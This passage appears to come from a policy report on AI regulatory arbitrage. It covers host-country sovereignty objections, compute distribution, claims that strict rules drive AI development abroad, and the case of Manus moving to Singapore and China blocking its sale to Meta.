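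### Why host countries object

Cloud oversight would give a government information about other countries' companies, and both American and Chinese law give those other countries reason to worry. Heim and colleagues note that American authorities used intelligence powers in 2022 to obtain data from at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. China's National Intelligence Law requires its companies to assist the intelligence services when told to. A Malaysian data centre that gave either government information about its customers could lose some of them.

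Chips that report their location make foreign buyers suspect that the chips could also be shut down remotely. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking or remote shutdown functions, citing calls in the US Congress for such features. Nvidia denied that they did. The early draft of the Chip Security Act did not require kill switches, but foreign buyers have no guarantee that a later law won't require them.

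The great powers don't trust each other with inspections. Trager and colleagues contrast AI with nuclear energy, where the countries that already had weapons shared an interest in stopping others from getting them. With AI, a government might use an international inspection to learn what a rival's best companies can do. Trager and colleagues would therefore leave the inspection of most firms to national regulators and have the international organisation assess those regulators. They also suggest starting with a small group of willing countries.

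Reporting to the host country's own regulator partly answers the sovereignty objection, because Malaysian officials would decide what to pass on to Washington. But it requires the host to have a regulator with good enough records, which Malaysia still lacked in December 2026.

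## How often do companies place stages abroad to avoid regulation?

Nobody has published a count of companies that place stages abroad to avoid regulation. The best-documented case is Chinese companies renting American chips in Southeast Asia, but most of the evidence for it comes from unnamed sources in newspaper reports. A few other companies have moved their headquarters, and some have kept products out of Europe. There is no well-documented example of what Nussbaum predicted in 2023, a company spreading all four stages over four countries to escape regulators.

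Companies may move work abroad to avoid regulation more often than is known, because those that do have good reason to give another explanation.

### What would show a motive

Internal documents would be the best evidence. An email that compares two countries' laws and recommends the country with lighter rules would settle the question, but such emails usually become public only through a lawsuit or a whistleblower.

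Timing is easier to observe than motive. If a company moves soon after a rule changes, and similar companies outside the rule stay where they are, the rule is a likely cause. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly did more training abroad after the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. China was also short of data centres, so the timing alone doesn't prove that they were avoiding the restriction.

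Moving a stage abroad when it would cost less to stay is also evidence that a company is avoiding regulation. The engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of data would have had little reason to make the trip if they could have used the same chips at home. Outsiders can rarely compare the costs, because they don't know what a company pays for power, chips and staff.

### A theory of regulatory competition

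Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. A company that finds the result too costly can leave the market.

Companies can also persuade a regulator to go easy on them, which is cheaper than moving. Lancieri and colleagues call this capture, and say that technology companies have captured Ireland's privacy regulator. The regulator's €530 million fine on TikTok doesn't fit that claim well, but its inaction on DeepSeek fits better. Threatening to leave can help a company capture a regulator, even if the company never intends to move.

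When many countries play this game at once, Lancieri and colleagues distinguish four outcomes, each of which would affect arbitrage differently:

| Global outcome | What countries do | Likely effect on arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Each sets its own rules and accepts some evasion | It continues |
| Harmonisation | They agree on treaties, recognise each other's decisions or coordinate rules | It shrinks among the countries that take part |
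| Unilateral imposition | One large market's rules become the standard elsewhere | Companies that want that market gain little from moving |
| Fragmentation | Each insists on its own regime whatever the cost | Moving helps less, because companies need a separate product for each market |

*AI regulation* (2025) argues that governments have to balance the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. If a government tolerates differences between countries' rules, companies can move to where the rules are lighter, but closing every gap may cut its own companies and users off from the rest of the world.

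The theory predicts "strategic fragmentation", in which countries insist on their own rules for areas such as computing infrastructure and training data but cooperate when they benefit from it. The American chip rule of November 2026 fits that prediction. The theory is less useful for estimating how common arbitrage is, because it identifies the choices companies have but doesn't measure how often they make each one.

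### The Brussels effect

A company that sells in the EU may find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to make two versions of its product. This is called unilateral imposition, or more commonly the "Brussels effect". Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which switched to USB-C charging worldwide after the EU required it. If AI worked the same way, moving a stage abroad would be pointless for any company with European customers.

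Whether EU rules spread beyond Europe depends on how much a separate version for Europe would cost. A second training run is so expensive that EU rules about training data could spread. Rules about deployment are less likely to, because switching off a feature for European users costs little. The EU can also lose its influence over training if the developer decides that serving Europe isn't worthwhile.

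Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because governments now treat AI as a matter of national security. They add that Meta and Apple have postponed or skipped European releases of their newest models and blamed unclear law.

### Products kept out of Europe

Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, from EU users. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and brought the features to European iPhones in April 2025. Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024 under a licence that barred EU-based companies from using the versions that could interpret images.

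Customers are much more likely to notice a withheld product than a moved server. Apple's and Meta's decisions to withhold products from the EU also suggest that moving servers isn't an effective way to avoid European law. Both companies had plenty of computing power outside the EU and could have served Europeans from there if that had been enough to avoid the rules.

These decisions are still weak evidence of how much regulation burdens companies. Apple's delay lasted less than a year, and a company can blame the law when a product isn't ready or hold a product back to pressure lawmakers.

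### Where the computing power is

In MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), the Japanese bank uses data from Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve to estimate how the world's most advanced AI computing power divides among countries in 2025–26:

| Place | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 75% |
| China | 15% |
| EU | Under 5% |
| Everywhere else | 5% |

"Everywhere else" includes Malaysia, Singapore, Japan, Britain and the Gulf states. If the leading developers were moving most of their training to small countries with light rules, that share should be larger. But American developers don't need to go abroad for light rules, because Congress hasn't passed a frontier model law, and most of the chips are already in the United States.

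Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts the share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%. That is a third of MUFG's figure for China, at least partly because the estimates use different data and Epoch AI's counts by owner. All of these figures are rough.

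OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, most of it from American ones. A small country that wanted to attract the two developers with light rules would therefore first have to attract a company like Microsoft or Amazon. American courts could still give that company orders about its data centres there.

Factors other than AI regulation explain most of these locations, and they differ by stage. Training can happen far from any user, wherever there are enough chips and electricity. Distance matters more for inference hosting. Frankfurt and Singapore are about 10,000 kilometres apart, so a signal takes at least 100 milliseconds to travel between them and back. A user would notice that delay in a spoken conversation but not in an answer that takes 20 seconds to write. Tax, investors and skilled staff have more influence on where a company puts its headquarters.

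### Do strict rules drive development away?

OpenAI made this argument to the British government, which had proposed letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. OpenAI wanted a broad exception instead. In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), OpenAI predicts that investment in AI infrastructure will go to countries whose rules encourage development, and that researchers will follow. It says it could invest in the United States because exceptions in American copyright law, such as fair use, protect AI developers.

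OpenAI's answer to the consultation is direct evidence of motive, because the company is explaining its own choice of location. But OpenAI was also lobbying for a change in the law. The consultation asked respondents how the proposal would affect them, with figures where possible, and OpenAI gave no estimate of lost investment or jobs. In the same answer, OpenAI says it chose Britain for its first international office in 2023, partly because of the country's researchers and engineers. Britain had no broad copyright exception for commercial AI training then either.

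OpenAI had made a stronger threat in May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI still sells in Europe.

There is better evidence that copyright affects where developers train. *Permission to Learn*, a paper from the British think tank Onward, notes that none of the most prominent language models are trained in Britain and that Stability AI, a London company, says it does all its training abroad. Onward blames legal uncertainty over copyright. Stability had another good reason to train abroad, though, since most of the chips are there.

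In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK government expects flexible copyright law to attract training, but says other factors matter too. It describes the evidence on copyright's effect on AI in Britain as "limited and uncertain", and doubts that reform would necessarily bring much investment. It no longer prefers the opt-out plan.

The report lists the EU, Japan and the United States as places where, under certain conditions, developers can lawfully train on public works without a licence, or at least argue that they can. Yet the EU has less than 5% of advanced computing power, so flexible copyright law isn't enough to attract it.

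*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the broader claim that safety rules hold companies back so much that countries must drop them to compete. Abiri relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who thinks Europe trails the United States in technology mostly because of fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets, and much less because of digital regulation.

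China is also a poor example of a country that got ahead by leaving AI unregulated. Abiri reports that Baidu had to delay its chatbot for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment.

In a survey by Tech Nation, a British network for start-ups, 43% of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters out of the country. Supporters of lighter rules can cite this result, but considering a move is much easier than making one, and the particular problems Abiri mentions when describing the survey are shortages of capital and AI talent.

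Much of Abiri's evidence comes from finance, cars and medicines, and concerns whether regulation slows innovation rather than where companies locate. One example is a British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision. Firms that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but stronger firms may have been more likely to get in and finish. Abiri also cites a review that found environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness, which is more relevant to relocation, although a training run is much easier to move than a steelworks.

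Rules probably influence where companies train AI models when several countries offer similar chips and power, but the evidence doesn't support the prediction that modest safety duties would make companies leave in large numbers.

### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks. It began at Butterfly Effect Technology, a Beijing company founded in 2022. A related company in Singapore, Butterfly Effect Pte, existed before the product launched in March 2025. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis of the case, separates the confirmed facts from the reported ones.

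In spring 2025 Manus raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, a Californian investor. US rules that took effect that January restrict American investment in some Chinese AI companies, and the Treasury began asking about the deal. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer, "almost immediately" after the questions began, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026).

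The timing is good evidence. The University of Technology Sydney (2026) also attributes Manus's move to its founders' wish to avoid American investment scrutiny and sell the company for billions. Manus denied that it had moved to get chips, saying that it doesn't develop large language models and so doesn't need advanced Nvidia chips (Malay Mail, 2025). That denial is plausible, but it doesn't address the investment rules.

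Manus seems to have moved to avoid American investment rules that applied to it because it was Chinese. It moved its headquarters and engineers, and there is no sign that it moved a training run to escape an AI law.

On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The press reported a price of between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. Ten days later China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal covering export controls, technology trade and foreign investment (Liao, 2026, *China to Look Into Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus, Ministry Says*).

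Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, went to Beijing in March to meet regulators. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report that the authorities then stopped them from leaving China. Chambers notes that the Wall Street Journal described this as guidance, not a formal ban, and that the commerce ministry said it knew nothing about the matter.

On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta replied that the deal "complied fully with applicable law". By then Meta had paid, the investors had received their money, and Manus's staff were working in Meta's Singapore office.

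Tencent and other original shareholders nevertheless bought Manus back from Meta, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). On 11 August Manus said it would operate independently again and delete some data that users had generated since the day the sale was announced (AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026).

### Did moving headquarters end China's power?

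Registering Manus abroad did not exempt it from Chinese regulation. China's rules on security reviews cover foreign investment made "indirectly", and the order referred to the Manus "project" without naming a company. Chambers infers that China treated the technology, the team and the earlier work in Beijing as one continuous business, regardless of where its owners had registered it. China published no reasoning to confirm this, and Chinese law doesn't allow an appeal.

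A test based on origin is harder to escape than the headquarters test in American chip rules. Moving Manus's head office could not change where its engineers had first built the product.

Chinese officials couldn't enter the Singapore office to enforce the order, but both founders were in China, and Tencent, one of the original investors, is a Chinese company. Semafor also suggests that Meta may not have wanted to risk the billions of dollars it earns each year from Chinese advertisers. China thus had more leverage over Manus and Meta than European authorities have ever had over Clearview. If the founders had stayed abroad and the buyer had earned nothing in China, the order might have been much harder to enforce.

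Singapore didn't resist China's intervention in the Meta-Manus deal. Gan (2026) told parliament in *Written reply to PQ on review on local AI start-up Manus' acquisition* that Singapore's merger rules rely on voluntary notification. In July a minister said that the intervention hadn't broken local law and that Singapore respected the security concerns of both China and the United States (Caixin's *Singapore Says China Didn’t Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal*, 2026).

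Lawyers and analysts disagree about what the Manus case means for other companies. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, concludes that moving to Singapore won't work for a business that remains, in substance, a Chinese strategic asset. Some analysts Semafor interviewed think Manus's mistake was to sell itself to a large American company less than six months after leaving China. Beijing had reportedly approved the move, and its order undid only the sale. The case therefore shows that China can stop the sale of a relocated company, but it is weaker evidence that China would stop a company from relocating.

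Other companies took it as a warning. Semafor cites a report that the Chinese AI companies Moonshot AI, StepFun and DeepRoute.ai were considering giving up their overseas holding structures.

### Can splitting a pipeline add regulators?

Manus moved to deal with one government's rules and came under scrutiny from two. Its case is the best argument that companies don't escape regulation by splitting a pipeline across countries. Every country involved gains a claim to regulate the company, which then has to satisfy all of them.

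American officials consider more than where a company is registered, too. The Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) lists the factors they consider, including where the company is headquartered, who owns it, where its revenue comes from, where it stores data and who controls its algorithms. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is registered in the Cayman Islands, but the United States still forced it to give up control of TikTok's American business. A joint venture with mostly American investors took over in January 2026, leaving ByteDance with less than 20%.

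One jurisdiction's refusal can stop an entire deal. Chambers describes the planned 2001 merger of General Electric and Honeywell, two American companies. The US Justice Department was willing to allow it if they sold some businesses, but the European Commission prohibited it. The merger agreement required European approval, so the deal collapsed.

A merger is an easier case for regulators, though, because the companies needed permission before they could close the deal. A company usually doesn't need permission from four governments to collect data in one country, train in another, host in a third and sell in a fourth. Regulators have to find out what it is doing and then build a case, and splitting the pipeline makes both harder.

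Adding regulators helps only if each one keeps enough evidence and power to act alone. Suppose a single regulator with the whole pipeline in its country has a 20% chance of stopping an unlawful service. If splitting the pipeline gives four regulators an independent 20% chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 59%. But if each regulator now sees so little that its own chance falls to 5%, the combined chance is about 19%, slightly below the original 20%. These percentages are invented, and real regulators aren't independent, since each may wait for another to act.

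The effect of a ban also depends on which country imposes it. In the face-recognition example, a ban in B, where the company has its head office, could close the business, while a ban in C would only make the company rent servers elsewhere.

Even when more countries claim authority over a company, they may achieve very little. Five European countries have fined Clearview but collected nothing, and more than a dozen data protection authorities responded to DeepSeek, but few got it to change its service. By contrast, a single Chinese order undid the sale of Manus, because the people and companies involved had too much to lose in China.
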